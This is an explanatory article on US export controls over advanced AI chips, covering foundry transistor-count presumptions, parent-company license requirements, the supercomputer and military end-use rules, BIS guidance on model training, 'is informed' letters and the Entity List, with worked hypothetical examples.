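The limit is 30 billion transistors in the finished package. For packages without high-bandwidth memory, it rises to 35 billion for shipments completed in 2027 and 40 billion from 2029. The preamble gives no separate figure for 2028. For comparison, Nvidia's A100 has about 54 billion transistors and its H100 about 80 billion.

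The company estimates the number of transistors by multiplying the area of each die by the number of transistors the manufacturing process can fit into a square millimeter, then adding up the dies in the package. TSMC's 7-nanometer process fits roughly 90 million per square millimeter, so a chip reaches 30 billion at about 330 square millimeters. The compute die in Huawei's original Ascend 910, from 2019, measured 456 square millimeters. At that density it has about 41 billion transistors, which is above the new limit but below the old red flag.

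BIS chose these measures because a foundry knows its own process and can get the transistor count from the packager. They are crude measures of AI performance, since many large chips are not used for AI, but they are much harder for a customer to lie about.

A designer's approved status doesn't remove its chips from 3A090. Nvidia is on the approved list, but its H200 is still in 3A090.a because of its actual performance. The list only lets the foundry rely on what Nvidia reports. In January 2025, BIS also restricted License Exception ACM so that manufacturers could use it for 3A090.a chips only if an approved or authorized designer had designed them.

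Authorized status was meant to be temporary. After 13 April 2026, a designer would have had to apply for approved status, and would have kept its authorized status for only 180 days after applying. A few days before that deadline, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Extension of Authorized Integrated Circuit (IC) Designer Status and Application Deadline* (2026) moved it to 31 December 2026, to give companies more time to apply and the agency more time to process applications. BIS expected the extension to produce about 20 more approved designers. Foundries must meanwhile vet authorized designers with a BIS questionnaire, on which any unresolved "yes" is a red flag. The questions include whether a freight company is listed as the final destination and whether anyone seems to be overpaying.

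### What the November 2026 rule closed

Since 19 November 2026, a transistor count by the foundry or an approved packager no longer overcomes the presumption for some designers' chips. *美, 동남아 우회 AI칩 '패스트트랙' 닫았다…韓 파운드리·후공정 악영향 우려* (이, 2026), a report in the South Korean trade press, says this applies to designers that are located in a D:1, D:4 or D:5 country or in Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, or whose ultimate parent is headquartered in one of those countries. These designers must qualify as approved or authorized designers, or their suppliers must get any license that a 3A090.a chip would require.

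For most of them, approved status is the only option left. None of the five newly added countries is in A:1 or A:5, so a designer headquartered there can't become authorized. A designer with its headquarters or ultimate parent in a D:5 country or Macau can't become approved either, because BIS thinks such companies could be pressured to give foundries false information.

According to the Korean report, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) wanted to stop a scheme in which a Chinese investor sets up a design company in Southeast Asia, keeps each chip under the transistor limit, and orders the chips from a foundry in South Korea or Taiwan. BIS says it wants oversight of companies from certain countries that use advanced factories in third countries. The restrictions also burden honest small designers, who were the main users of the transistor routes, and the companies that serve them. Samsung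 and five other Korean companies are on the list of approved packagers.

### A chip from Singapore to Taiwan and back

Suppose a small design company in Singapore is owned by its local founders and is not on BIS's approved list. It designs a chip for security cameras and orders it from TSMC on the 7-nanometer process. Each die measures 200 square millimeters, so it holds about 18 billion transistors.

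The design company probably used American software, and TSMC's factory certainly contains machines based on US technology. If the chip is classified under 3A090, the advanced computing rule makes it subject to the EAR as soon as TSMC makes it. TSMC must presume that the chip is in 3A090 because of the manufacturing process used.

TSMC sends the dies to ASE, an approved packager in Taiwan. The dies stay in Taiwan, where no destination requirement now applies, so this step normally needs no license even under the presumption. ASE has to consider the presumption again when it ships the finished chips to the designer in Singapore.

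Until November 2026, whether the presumption held would have depended on how many dies ASE put in the package. ASE's attestation would have been enough to overcome it for a package with one die and 18 billion transistors, but not for one with two dies and 36 billion. A customer could hide the two-die plan from TSMC, which would see an order for modest dies, but could not easily hide it from ASE.

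Now the count makes no difference, because the designer is in Singapore. ASE must treat even the single-die chip as 3A090.a, and Singapore is one of the five countries for which those chips need a license. The designer can apply for approved status, or ASE can apply for a license.

The presumption applies only to foundries and packagers. Once the designer has the chips, it can classify them by their actual performance. A slow camera chip may not need a license to be sent to a buyer in Vietnam, for example. If a chip does exceed the thresholds, the designer needs a license to send it there, even though the designer, factory and buyer are all foreign.

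### The warning about Huawei's Ascend chips

BIS has also tried to use these rules against chips that Chinese companies design and make for themselves. In May 2025, on the same day it announced it would not enforce the AI Diffusion Rule, it issued guidance on Chinese AI chips that named the Ascend 910B, 910C and 910D.

The argument rests on General Prohibition Ten, which bars dealing in an item with knowledge of a violation connected with it. A Chinese chip above the 3A090 thresholds was probably designed with US software or made on machines based on US technology, which would make it subject to the EAR. In that case, the designer needed a license to send its design to the foundry, and the foundry needed one to send back the chips. If they had no licenses, they broke the rules, and anyone who knows this and then buys, sells, finances or uses the chips may be breaking them too. BIS told companies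 to check with their suppliers that the licenses existed. It said it would not take action against people who obtained a chip only to test what it could do.

The guidance created no new prohibition, but BIS's public warning would make it hard for a buyer to claim ignorance.

In its first press release, BIS said that using Ascend chips "anywhere in the world" violates US export controls. It soon replaced this with a milder statement about alerting companies to the risks of using advanced Chinese chips, but kept the same reasoning in the guidance itself. The revised wording fits the legal argument better, because a violation depends on how the particular chip was made and what its user knows.

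China's Commerce Ministry said the US measures were still discriminatory despite the new wording, and accused the United States of undermining the two countries' recent trade talks in Geneva. On 21 May, it warned that any organization or person that carried out the measures, or helped to, might be violating China's law against foreign sanctions. A company doing business in both countries could then face legal risk whether it used the chips or refused them for the reason BIS gave.

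Some evidence suggests that the warning had an effect outside China. On 19 May 2025 a Malaysian deputy minister announced a national AI project that would run on Ascend servers, and her office withdrew the remarks the next day without giving a reason. BIS has little power to enforce its interpretation of the rules inside China, where Huawei sells most of its AI chips.

### The dispute over US jurisdiction

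Foreign governments have objected to this kind of law for decades, because states normally regulate what happens on their own territory and what their own nationals do. In 1982, when the Reagan administration tried to stop European companies from supplying equipment made with US technology for a Soviet gas pipeline, the European Community replied that goods and technology have no nationality. On this view, a sale of chips by a Taiwanese foundry to a Singaporean customer is for Taiwan and Singapore to regulate, even if the foundry made the chips with American machines. The United States lifted the pipeline sanctions within months, but it never gave up its claim to legal authority over foreign goods made with US technology.

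The United States replies that access to its technology comes with conditions. In this view, a foundry that buys US machines knows what the EAR require and can buy other machines if it doesn't want to comply. The United States also argues that it has a security interest in how people use its technology anywhere in the world. The Bureau of Industry and Security justifies the November 2026 rule in these terms, as a control on computing power "based on U.S. technology".

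BIS's own case for the controls weakens the argument that companies choose to use US tools, because it holds that they can hardly make such chips without them. The security argument doesn't depend on choice, but any country could make it about its own technology. The United States has made some concessions to its allies. One of the December 2024 rules on chip-making equipment exempts a list of countries, including Japan and the Netherlands, that have comparable controls or that the US trusts to adopt them.

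TSMC complies mainly because it needs American machines, software and customers, and less because of the legal theory behind the rules. US leverage will shrink if competitive equipment becomes available elsewhere. China has also copied the method of extending export rules to goods made abroad. In October 2025 it announced that foreign companies would need its permission to ship certain goods if Chinese rare earths made up 0.1 percent or more of their value, or if the goods had been made abroad with Chinese rare-earth technology. In November it suspended the rule for a year as part of a trade truce with the United States.

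## License requirements that follow the buyer's parent company

Under BIS's first chip rule, in October 2022, the license requirement depended on a chip's destination, regardless of who owned the buyer. Nvidia needed a license to ship an A100 to a company in Shanghai, but not to that company's subsidiary in Singapore. As long as the chips stayed in Singapore, the subsidiary could run them in its own data center, and its parent's engineers could use them remotely from China.

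Since 17 November 2023, BIS has also required a license to send controlled AI chips to a company in any foreign country if the company or its ultimate parent is headquartered in Macau or a Country Group D:5 country. Most of the debate is about Chinese companies, but D:5 also includes Russia, Iran and about twenty other countries. If BIS's D:5 list differs from the State Department's list of embargoed countries, the State Department's list prevails.

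According to BIS's *Frequently Asked Questions (FAQs) for "Export Controls on Semiconductor Manufacturing Items"* (2023), even worldwide controls don't cover shipments into the United States. A Chinese company's subsidiary in California can therefore buy an H100 there without an export license, but it needs one to send the chip to its own office in Tokyo.

### From section 744.23 to section 742.6

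BIS first put the requirement in section 744.23(a)(3)(i) of the EAR, among the end-use and end-user controls. It covered chips "for an entity" with a headquarters or ultimate parent in a D:5 country or Macau, and BIS gave the example of a Chinese-headquartered cloud provider operating abroad. It applied only in countries where the destination requirement didn't, so together the two requirements covered every country outside the United States. Like most controls in part 744, it depended on what the exporter knew at the time of shipment.

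In January 2025, the AI Diffusion Rule moved the requirement for upper-tier chips into section 742.6(a)(6)(iii)(A), as part of a worldwide license requirement. The June 2026 text of *Regional stability* in the eCFR, the government's online edition of federal regulations, required a license to send these chips "to or within any destination worldwide". Because every foreign buyer needed a license, the paragraph didn't mention headquarters. It also didn't mention the seller's knowledge. On its face, a seller whose customer had lied about its parent company could therefore unknowingly violate the new version, but not the old one.

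In May 2025, BIS announced that it would not enforce the AI Diffusion Rule. The paragraph covering the most advanced chips came from that rule, so exporters asked whether the license requirement for Chinese-owned companies still applied to those chips.

### The guidance of 31 May 2026

BIS answered the question a year later. In its *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026), it said that the 2023 requirement still applied to upper-tier chips in every country outside the United States. BIS reasoned that the requirement predated the AI Diffusion Rule, so the decision not to enforce that rule's destination requirements helped only buyers without a headquarters or ultimate parent in a D:5 country or Macau. On 17 June, BIS added in its *Frequently Asked Questions about Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements* (2026) that the guidance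 covered servers and other products containing these chips, including those in the ".z" entries.

BIS's reading fits the regulation, since "any destination worldwide" plainly includes a Chinese subsidiary in Malaysia, but it fits the 2025 announcement less well. BIS now describes that announcement as a decision not to enforce the rule's "new compliance requirements". Rosenbaum and Levitt (2026), in *BIS Publishes Guidance Regarding License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items*, a post for the law firm Holland & Knight, summarize the announcement as saying that BIS would not enforce the rule at all. An exporter who read it that way had little reason to think that BIS was still enforcing part of one paragraph.

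On 12 May 2026, Congress's audit office, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), decided that the non-enforcement announcement was a "rule" under the Congressional Review Act, so it could not formally take effect until BIS submitted it to both houses of Congress and the head of the GAO. Rosenbaum and Levitt expect little practical impact, because the GAO can't make BIS enforce anything. But for a few months companies had to work with a regulation that BIS would not enforce, under a policy that, in the GAO's view, had not formally taken effect.

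BIS offered no amnesty for sales that exporters had made in the meantime. It pointed them to its procedure for voluntarily disclosing violations. A law firm writing on the legal news site Mondaq (2026) sees this as a possible sign of tougher enforcement.

BIS gave some temporary relief to companies that were already running the chips. Under General Prohibition Ten, a data center operator that learned from the guidance that its servers had needed a license might have had to switch them off. BIS said that, until further notice, the guidance did not require "bona fide operators of data centers" who otherwise comply with the EAR to stop using, storing, disposing of or servicing such items. Rosenbaum and Levitt point out that BIS did not define "bona fide operators" or say when further guidance might come. The relief did not cover new purchases, so a supplier needed a license to send another server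 to a Chinese-owned data center in Johor, even if the data center qualified to keep its existing servers running.

The November 2026 rule kept the parent-company requirement but rewrote section 742.6(a)(6)(iii)(A), the paragraph on which the May 2026 guidance relied. In the rule's preamble, the Bureau of Industry and Security describes the requirement as an existing control and calls the new data center control a "logical extension" of it. But exporters should check the paragraph numbers in the guidance against the amended text before relying on them.

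### Whose headquarters matters

A chip sale can involve several companies. Section 748.5 of the EAR distinguishes the purchaser, who agrees to buy the item; intermediate consignees, such as freight companies, who help deliver it; the ultimate consignee, who receives it; and the end user, who receives and uses it. One company often has more than one of these roles.

Because the 2023 text uses the word "for," the license requirement still applies when a Dutch reseller buys servers for a Chinese company's subsidiary in Rotterdam. The analysis on Mondaq therefore advises exporters to check the headquarters and ultimate parent of the end user as well as those of the immediate customer. The wording is less clear when a Chinese-owned company pays for servers that a Dutch company will receive and use. An exporter in that position can ask BIS for an advisory opinion.

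An exporter that wants to use License Exception NAC, for example to send gaming cards to a Chinese-owned company in Japan, has to notify BIS even though Japan is a close US partner. According to the 2023 FAQs, a notice can name only one ultimate consignee and one end user, a distributor can't be a party to it, and BIS's clearance is valid only for the exporter that filed the notice.

The company that owns a data center building may not own the servers inside. If a Chinese company's subsidiary puts its own servers in a building owned by a Malaysian company, the subsidiary is the end user, and the landlord's nationality doesn't remove the license requirement. If the Malaysian company owns and runs the servers and sells computing time on them, it is ordinarily the end user.

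### What counts as a headquarters or an ultimate parent

As of 2024, Section 744.23 did not define "headquartered" or "ultimate parent". Most cases are easy to decide without definitions, but companies with unusual structures have had to rely on the ordinary meaning of the words.

A company's headquarters can be in a different country from where it is located or incorporated. BIS distinguishes headquarters from location in its 2023 FAQs, where it discusses a company "located in China but headquartered in the U.S." ByteDance, the company that created TikTok, has its top holding company in the Cayman Islands and says that global institutional investors own about 60 percent of it. The requirement still applies to ByteDance because its headquarters is in Beijing.

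A holding company in the middle of the ownership chain doesn't affect the license requirement, because the test applies to the company at the top. The test is harder to apply when the top company is itself a holding company, with a registered address in Singapore and managers who work in Shenzhen. The US Supreme Court addressed a similar problem in *Hertz Corp. v. Friend* (2010), a case about which courts could hear a lawsuit. It held that a company's principal place of business is normally its headquarters, provided that its officers direct the business from there and don't just hold board meetings there. The decision doesn't govern the EAR, but under the same approach, the Singapore company would be headquartered in China.

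It would also be a sensible way to treat a company that moves. The fashion retailer Shein, for example, moved its headquarters from China to Singapore but kept most of its suppliers and many of its staff in China. A company with no parent in a D:5 country or Macau could fall outside the requirement if its senior managers really move before the sale, but changing only its official address should not be enough. Exporters have reason to be suspicious if the move came shortly before a large order for chips.

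"Ultimate parent" is harder to apply when a company has more than one owner. A company that owns most of another and appoints its board is its parent on any ordinary reading. A minority investor usually isn't, but the 2023 text set no ownership threshold. BIS used the phrase "majority-owned" elsewhere in section 744.23, in the standards for reviewing license applications, but not to define a parent. In a joint venture split 60–40, the larger shareholder is normally the parent. If a Chinese and a Malaysian company each own half, the exporter would have to look at who appoints the directors, who has the casting vote and who runs the business. If the answer is still unclear, the exporter can ask BIS.

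(The separate 50 percent rule for companies on restricted-party lists does use a numerical test, but BIS's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) suspends it through 10 January 2027.)

The company's accounts are a good place to start, because international accounting standards require a company to name its parent and, if different, whoever ultimately controls it. Crowell & Moring recommend also tracing the ultimate beneficial owners, the people who own or control the company at the end of the ownership chain. This can uncover a hidden corporate parent, but it can also reveal facts that the wording of the 2023 test doesn't cover. For example, if a businesswoman in Shanghai personally owns a company that is genuinely run from Singapore, the company has a Chinese owner but no Chinese parent company.

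### A subsidiary in Osaka and a hosting firm in Oslo

A hypothetical cloud company headquartered in Shenzhen owns a Cayman Islands company, which owns a Singapore company, which owns a data center business in Osaka. The Osaka business has Japanese managers and orders 100 servers with B200 chips from a seller in California.

An Osaka business whose ultimate parent is in Shenzhen needs a license to buy B200 servers, even if its managers are Japanese and two other companies sit between it and the parent. None of the destination requirements applies to Japan, and a Japanese-owned competitor could normally buy the same servers without a license. License Exception NAC doesn't cover the B200, so the Osaka business can't use it.

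Under the 2023 rule, the application would also have faced a presumption of denial. Fenwick's *BIS Publishes New FAQs Related to Updated Advanced Computing/Supercomputing Rules* describes this presumption as applying to companies with a Chinese parent.

Suppose Norwegian founders own 70 percent of a hosting firm in Oslo and run it from there. A Chinese internet company owns the other 30 percent and appoints one of the firm's five directors. The seller doesn't need a license under this requirement, because the firm is headquartered in Norway and the Chinese investor is not its parent.

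The answer could change if a shareholder agreement let the Chinese investor appoint three of the five directors, because the seller would then have good reason to treat it as the parent despite its 30 percent stake. It could also change if the servers were going to the investor's own office in Oslo, because they would then be for the investor, whoever signed the order. Under the suspended 50 percent rule, BIS treats a significant minority stake or overlapping board membership as a red flag, according to ArentFox Schiff's *BIS Adds New FAQs to Clarify Affiliates Rule*. That guidance concerns listed companies, but a chip seller would be wise to check for the same ties.

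If the investor later raises its stake to 60 percent, the seller of the firm's next server needs a license. The servers already in Oslo are a harder case, because the requirement applies to exports, reexports and transfers, and a sale of shares doesn't move the servers or obviously give them a new end user. If the firm then hands them over to its new parent's Norwegian subsidiary, that is a transfer and needs a license. So a Chinese company that can't buy chips may still gain control of some by buying a company that has them, unless another rule or the Norwegian government prevents it.

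### Chinese customers of non-Chinese data centers

The larger gap exists even without a takeover, because the parent-company requirement applies to companies that receive chips, not to customers that only rent computing time. Before November 2026, the Oslo firm could have bought thousands of B200s without a license and rented out computing time on all of them to the Shenzhen company. By contrast, the Osaka subsidiary needed a license for a single server, even if it planned to serve only Japanese hospitals.

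The requirement therefore gave Chinese companies a reason to rent from foreign-owned data centers instead of building their own. Renting has some advantages for US security, since the chips stay with an owner who can cut off the customer and is easier for US officials to question. But a Chinese developer can still train a model on rented chips, and preventing that is one of the main purposes of the chip controls.

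BIS does not concede that every earlier arrangement of this kind was lawful. Morrison Foerster reports that the November 2026 rule includes "significant but contestable assertions" about the legal status of earlier data center projects that gave such companies remote access. BIS's 2009 advisory opinion on remote computing supports the operators' position. The new data center control applies the headquarters and ultimate-parent test to customers too, but only above a set amount of computing power.

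## Prohibited uses: supercomputers, weapons, and military and intelligence work

A chip can be too slow for ECCN 3A090 and still need a license because of what the buyer will do with it. Part 744 of the EAR has separate rules for supercomputers, military work, military intelligence and weapons of mass destruction. Each applies when the seller has knowledge of the prohibited use or user, but they cover different items and countries:

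| Rule | Items | Places | How BIS reviews applications |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supercomputers, § 744.23 | Listed chips and computers | Macau and D:5 countries | Usually a presumption of denial |
| Military, § 744.21 | Listed items | Burma, Cambodia, China, Nicaragua, Venezuela | Presumption of denial |
| Military, § 744.21 | Everything subject to the EAR | Belarus, Russia | Denial, except for some food and medicine |
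| Military intelligence, § 744.22 | Everything subject to the EAR | Belarus, Burma, Cambodia, China, Russia, Venezuela, and countries in E:1 and E:2 | Presumption of denial |
| Nuclear, § 744.2 | Everything subject to the EAR | Anywhere except a list of close partners | Case by case |
| Missiles and drones, § 744.3 | Everything subject to the EAR | D:4 countries; almost anywhere if the missile or drone is to deliver weapons of mass destruction | Case by case |
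| Chemical and biological, § 744.4 | Everything subject to the EAR | Anywhere | Case by case |

### The supercomputer rule

The Bureau of Industry and Security introduced the supercomputer rule in October 2022, with China as its target. A year later it widened the rule from China and Macau to all the D:5 countries and Macau. A seller needs a license if it knows that a listed item will go into a supercomputer in one of those places or into parts for one, or will be used to install, run or repair one.

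BIS's *"Supercomputer," "advanced-node integrated circuits," and semiconductor manufacturing equipment end use controls* lists ECCNs for more ordinary processors and servers, such as 3A991 and 5A992. It leaves out 3A090 and 4A090, which need a license for those destinations anyway. The rule therefore matters most for chips like the H20 that fall below the performance thresholds.

The Bureau of Industry and Security defines a supercomputer as a computing system with a theoretical peak of at least 100 petaflops in 64-bit arithmetic, or 200 in 32-bit arithmetic, within 41,600 cubic feet. A petaflop is a thousand trillion calculations per second. The volume equals 400 rack positions, each four feet square and six and a half feet high, and it can span adjacent floors.

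Nvidia's data sheet for the H100 gives a peak of 67 trillion 64-bit calculations per second, so 100 petaflops takes 100,000 ÷ 67, or 1,493 chips. They would fit into about 47 racks, with four eight-chip servers in each. The same calculation for other Nvidia chips, using preliminary figures for Rubin, the successor to the B200 generation, gives:

| Chip | 64-bit speed (trillions per second) | 32-bit speed (trillions per second) | Chips needed | Their combined TPP |
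|---|---|---|---|---|
| H20 | 1 | 44 | 4,546 | 11 million |
| H100 | 67 | 67 | 1,493 | 24 million |
| B200 | 37 | 75 | 2,667 | 96 million |
| Rubin | 33 | 130 | 1,539 | 215 million |

The smallest system of Rubin chips that counts as a supercomputer has about nine times the TPP of the smallest such H100 system, and twenty times that of the smallest such H20 system. Weather forecasting and nuclear simulation need 64-bit arithmetic, but developers train AI models mostly in 16-bit and 8-bit formats, and Nvidia has devoted a growing share of its chips to those formats. A system of H20, B200 or Rubin chips reaches the 32-bit threshold before the 64-bit one.

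The supercomputer definition can be a poor measure of AI computing power, as DeepSeek's V3 cluster shows. Its 2,048 H800s could each do about 67 trillion calculations per second at 32 bits and about one trillion at 64 bits. The cluster's totals were therefore 137 petaflops at 32 bits and 2 at 64, below both thresholds. The same number of H100s would reach 137 petaflops at 64 bits and count as a supercomputer, although the two chips do 8-bit arithmetic at the same speed.

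This calculation leaves out TF32, a format on Nvidia's chips that stores a number in 32 bits but multiplies with only 19 of them. If TF32 counts as 32-bit arithmetic, the DeepSeek cluster had about 1,000 petaflops, and 405 H100s are enough for a supercomputer. Researchers at the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, argued in April 2025 that DeepSeek's cluster and one that Tencent had built with H20s probably both broke the rule. The definition doesn't mention TF32 or software that imitates 64-bit arithmetic on low-precision hardware. Nvidia advertises another 64-bit figure for Rubin based on such software, 200 trillion operations per second, and at that speed 500 Rubin chips would be enough for a supercomputer.

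An operator could also stay under the threshold by spreading its servers out. With one eight-chip H20 server in each of the 400 rack positions, the volume would hold 3,200 chips with a combined 141 petaflops. At that density, no 41,600 cubic feet of the hall would reach 200 petaflops, however large the hall was. This would waste floor space and cable, but the chips could still work together.

The definition still covers the clusters that developers use for the largest models, because these contain tens of thousands of closely packed chips. It is a poor guide to what smaller clusters can do. BIS instead used TPP for its November 2026 data center control, with a threshold of 12 million, equal to about 760 H100s or 330 B200s.

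No license exception applies to the supercomputer rule. BIS presumes denial for most applications, but presumes approval if the end user is headquartered in the United States or an A:5 or A:6 country and doesn't have a majority owner headquartered in Macau or a D:5 country. An American carmaker that wants to run crash simulations in Shanghai has a much better chance than a Chinese one. If a foreign-made product that needs no license under the section could do the same job, BIS reviews the application case by case.

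(Section 744.23 also covers supplies for advanced chip factories and for makers of chip-making machines. Those controls limit China's ability to make its own chips and don't depend on what anyone computes with them.)

### Military users and companies that supply them

Under BIS's *Restrictions on certain 'military end uses' or 'military end users'*, a seller needs a license if it knows an item is even partly for a military end use or a military end user. For China, the requirement covers only the items in BIS's *Supplement No. 2 to Part 744*, a list that ranges from depleted uranium to ordinary chips and computers. The most advanced AI chips need a license for China anyway, but BIS reviews the application under the stricter military standard if the chips are for a military use or user.

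Military end use means building an item into a weapon or other military equipment, or using it to help develop, produce, operate, maintain or repair such equipment. Putting a processor in a missile qualifies, as does using a server to design one. Military end users include the armed forces, the national police, most government intelligence agencies, and any person or company "whose actions or functions are intended to support" military end uses.

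That last category causes the most trouble for sellers. Suppose a Chinese software company earns most of its money from delivery firms but also maintains the guidance software in the army's rocket launchers. A seller needs a license to supply listed servers for the guidance work because of how they will be used. If the company is also a military end user, the seller needs a license to supply listed servers for its work for delivery firms too, because the user test applies whatever the item is for.

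The definition sets no minimum share of revenue. A seller could argue that a company that makes 2 percent of its sales in defense, by maintaining rocket launchers, doesn't exist to support military end uses. BIS could answer that this maintenance is one of the company's functions, and that one such function is enough. The seller would have a much better case if the company sold the army only the same delivery maps it sells to everyone else, since ordinary maps don't obviously help anyone build or operate a weapon.

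BIS publishes a Military End-User List, but it doesn't include every military end user in China, so sellers must also investigate unlisted buyers there. This rule applies to a Chinese military end user in another country, such as a defense contractor's office in Germany, only if BIS has listed it.

BIS's *End-Use and End-User Based Export Controls, Including U.S. Persons Activities Controls* (July 2024) proposed a separate category for companies that support the military without being part of it. This would have made the software company easier to classify, but supplying it might not have become any easier, because the proposal widened the military controls overall.

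### Military intelligence and weapons of mass destruction

The military-intelligence rule covers fewer users but many more goods. BIS's *Expansion of Certain End-Use and End-User Controls* (2021) created the rule, which took effect in March 2021. It applies to everything subject to the EAR, so even an office printer for a Chinese military-intelligence body needs a license.

BIS's *Restrictions on exports, reexports, and transfers (in-country) to certain military-intelligence end uses* names one Chinese military-intelligence body, the Intelligence Bureau of the Joint Staff Department. Other intelligence or reconnaissance units of the Chinese armed forces are also covered if they are in China. The Ministry of State Security, China's civilian spy agency, falls under the military rule instead, which has a shorter list of goods.

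The definition of a military-intelligence end use covers only work on military equipment that supports an intelligence unit. A model that translates intercepted phone calls may not count as military equipment, but chips for training it would still need a license if the seller knew they were for the Intelligence Bureau, because the Bureau is a prohibited user.

The weapons rules apply to companies, universities and governments. BIS's *Restrictions on certain chemical and biological weapons end-uses* covers the design, production, stockpiling and repair of such weapons in any country. The nuclear rule covers research on explosive devices, and the missile rule covers rockets and drones with a range of 300 kilometers or more in D:4 countries. A seller that knows a laboratory will use its chips to simulate a warhead or design a nerve agent therefore needs a license, however slow the chips are.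 BIS reviews license applications case by case, and for missiles and for chemical and biological weapons it denies those that would make a material contribution to the weapon.

The usual knowledge test applies, and a footnote in BIS's *Restrictions on certain nuclear end-uses* confirms that it includes having reason to know.

### Work by US persons

The EAR normally regulate goods, software and technology, but section 744.6 regulates what people do. It applies to US citizens and permanent residents wherever they are, to companies organized under US law and their foreign branches, and to anyone in the United States. They need a license to support the weapons activities above, or military intelligence in the countries covered by section 744.22, even if every item involved is outside the EAR.

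Under the eCFR text, support includes shipping foreign goods between foreign countries for one of these uses. It also includes performing a contract, service or job that the person knows may assist one of them. An American engineer in Dubai would need a license to help the Intelligence Bureau train a model on entirely foreign hardware, while an Emirati colleague doing the same work would not need one under this section.

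These limits don't extend to ordinary military work, though the State Department has separate rules on American help with foreign weapons. The authority Congress gave BIS in 2018 covered only support for weapons of mass destruction and for foreign military intelligence services. In December 2022 Congress widened the second category to foreign military, security or intelligence services. BIS relied on the wider authority in its 2024 proposal, but as of August 2026 section 744.6 still listed no military users other than military intelligence.

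### When training a model needs a license

Most of these rules are older than the current generation of AI models. On 13 May 2025 BIS explained how it would apply them, in BIS's *Policy Statement on Controls that May Apply to Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025). It said that access to advanced chips for training AI models could enable military-intelligence and weapons uses in D:5 countries and Macau, and that three activities might need a license:

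- supplying advanced chips to anyone, including a foreign cloud provider, who will use them to train models for a party headquartered in a D:5 country or Macau;
- changing the end use or end user of chips already delivered, so that they train models for such a party;
- any support or service by a US person that may assist such training.

In each case, the person needs a license only if they know that the model will be used for weapons of mass destruction or military intelligence. A cloud provider in Frankfurt that rents 5,000 chips to a Beijing company for a shopping assistant knows that it is serving a Chinese customer, but under the statement that is not enough to require a license. If the customer mentions that the Intelligence Bureau has ordered a version of the model, the provider also knows of the prohibited user and needs a license before it puts the chips to that use.

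The statement covers only training, so a provider that runs a finished model for such a customer has to consult the underlying rules. The statement also omits ordinary military end uses, although section 744.21 may still apply to the chips. It concerns the hardware and the work of US persons, and BIS did not declare cloud computing itself to be an export.

BIS has also warned that it may add a foreign company to the Entity List for training models that could support these uses for parties headquartered in Macau or a D:5 country, even if the company has complied with the EAR. For a data center operator that depends on American chips, this may be a stronger reason for caution than the license requirement.

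### The dispute over what a provider can know

Law firms quickly noticed the importance of the word "knowledge". Miller & Chevalier's *Trade Compliance Flash* called the statement a potentially broader catch-all control than the AI model restrictions BIS was abandoning. The firm argued that by warning cloud providers about customers in China, BIS may have made it easier to impute knowledge to those providers later. Hughes Hubbard's *BIS Lays Groundwork for More High Probability Based Enforcement* took a similar view and described the warning as especially relevant to foreign data centers with Chinese clients.

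The main objection is that training a model, unlike building a missile part, is dual-use. A model that summarizes contracts can also summarize intercepted messages. Its developer may not know during training who will eventually use it, and the cloud provider knows less. The provider can measure how many chips a customer uses and for how long, but it often has no right to inspect the customer's data, and encryption may prevent inspection. The statement would rarely apply under a strict reading of the knowledge test, but it could apply to almost every large Chinese training run if BIS infers knowledge from a customer's nationality and the size of its order.

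Knowledge includes awareness of a high probability, so a provider can have it without seeing inside the model. The provider can check who owns a customer, whether the customer shares an address with a military institute, and whether it advertises defense work. BIS published guidance on such checks the same day. According to the law firm Wiley Rein's *BIS Rescinds AI Diffusion Rule*, BIS told chip sellers to look harder at data centers able to run more than 10 megawatts of servers with advanced chips. Nvidia's eight-chip H100 server draws up to about 10 kilowatts, so a site of that size could run roughly 8,000 H100s.

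These checks should work against a customer with visible military ties, but they do little about a commercial developer that trains a general-purpose model in good faith and sells it to the military a year later. The Bureau of Industry and Security largely gave up on proving purpose in November 2026, when it based its data center control on the location of the customer's headquarters and the amount of computing power. It still made an exception based on purpose for commercial recommender systems, such as those online shops use to suggest products.

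### "Is informed" letters

BIS can also require a license by notifying a company, even if the company doesn't know of a prohibited use or user. Lawyers call these notices "is informed" letters, because the EAR allow BIS to "inform" a person of a requirement. BIS only has to find an unacceptable risk that the goods will reach a prohibited use or user. If it gives notice orally, it must confirm it in writing within two working days. A company that hasn't received a letter still has to follow the ordinary rules.

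On 26 August 2022, Nvidia received such a notice for the A100 and the forthcoming H100. Effective immediately, it needed a license to send either chip, or systems containing them, to China or Russia. The requirement also covered any future Nvidia chip that matched the A100 in both peak performance and connection speed. Five days later, Nvidia told investors that the government had cited the risk of military end use, and that about $400 million of expected quarterly sales to China could be affected. AMD disclosed a similar requirement for its MI250 chip but did not expect a material effect on its business.

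Before the companies received the letters in August, Nvidia could sell A100s to a Chinese university's chemistry department if it had no knowledge of a prohibited use. Afterwards it needed a license for the same sale, even if the department had no military connection. Within days, the government let Nvidia continue some work in China needed to develop the H100, and let it fill orders through its Hong Kong facility for a year.

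A letter lets BIS act without giving buyers time to stockpile. But it binds only the company that receives it, so a distributor that already held A100s was not bound by the one sent to Nvidia. Competitors may not know the new limit, and outsiders can't comment on it. The public learned of the 2022 letters because listed companies must disclose important news to investors, and a private company might have said nothing.

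The 2022 letters were the sole basis for the A100 license requirement for only eight weeks. BIS released its first chip rule, which covered the A100, on 7 October 2022, and from 21 October every seller needed a license to send such chips to China. BIS used a letter again in April 2025 for the H20, citing the risk of use in a Chinese supercomputer, although section 744.23 provides for notices about shipments "to a certain end-user" and not to a whole country.

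## Named companies and their subsidiaries: the Entity List and the 50 percent rule

BIS can also name specific buyers and require licenses to supply them. It first published its Entity List in February 1997, to warn exporters about foreign organizations linked to weapons of mass destruction. The list now includes companies, universities, government bodies and individuals involved in many other activities.

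Exporting the most advanced AI chips to China requires a license regardless of the buyer, so the Entity List matters more for other goods. A seller may need a license to send even ordinary processors, network switches and spare fans to a listed company in Beijing. BIS may also refuse a listed company a chip that it would approve for another Chinese buyer.

### How a company gets on the list

A committee of officials from Commerce, State, Defense, Energy and sometimes the Treasury decides which names go on the Entity List. Under BIS's *§ 744.11 License requirements*, the committee needs reasonable cause to believe, based on specific facts, that a company has acted against US national security or foreign policy interests or poses a significant risk of doing so. The company need not have broken any US rule. BIS's *Entity List FAQs* (2016, updated November 2025) says the activities don't have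 to involve items subject to the EAR.

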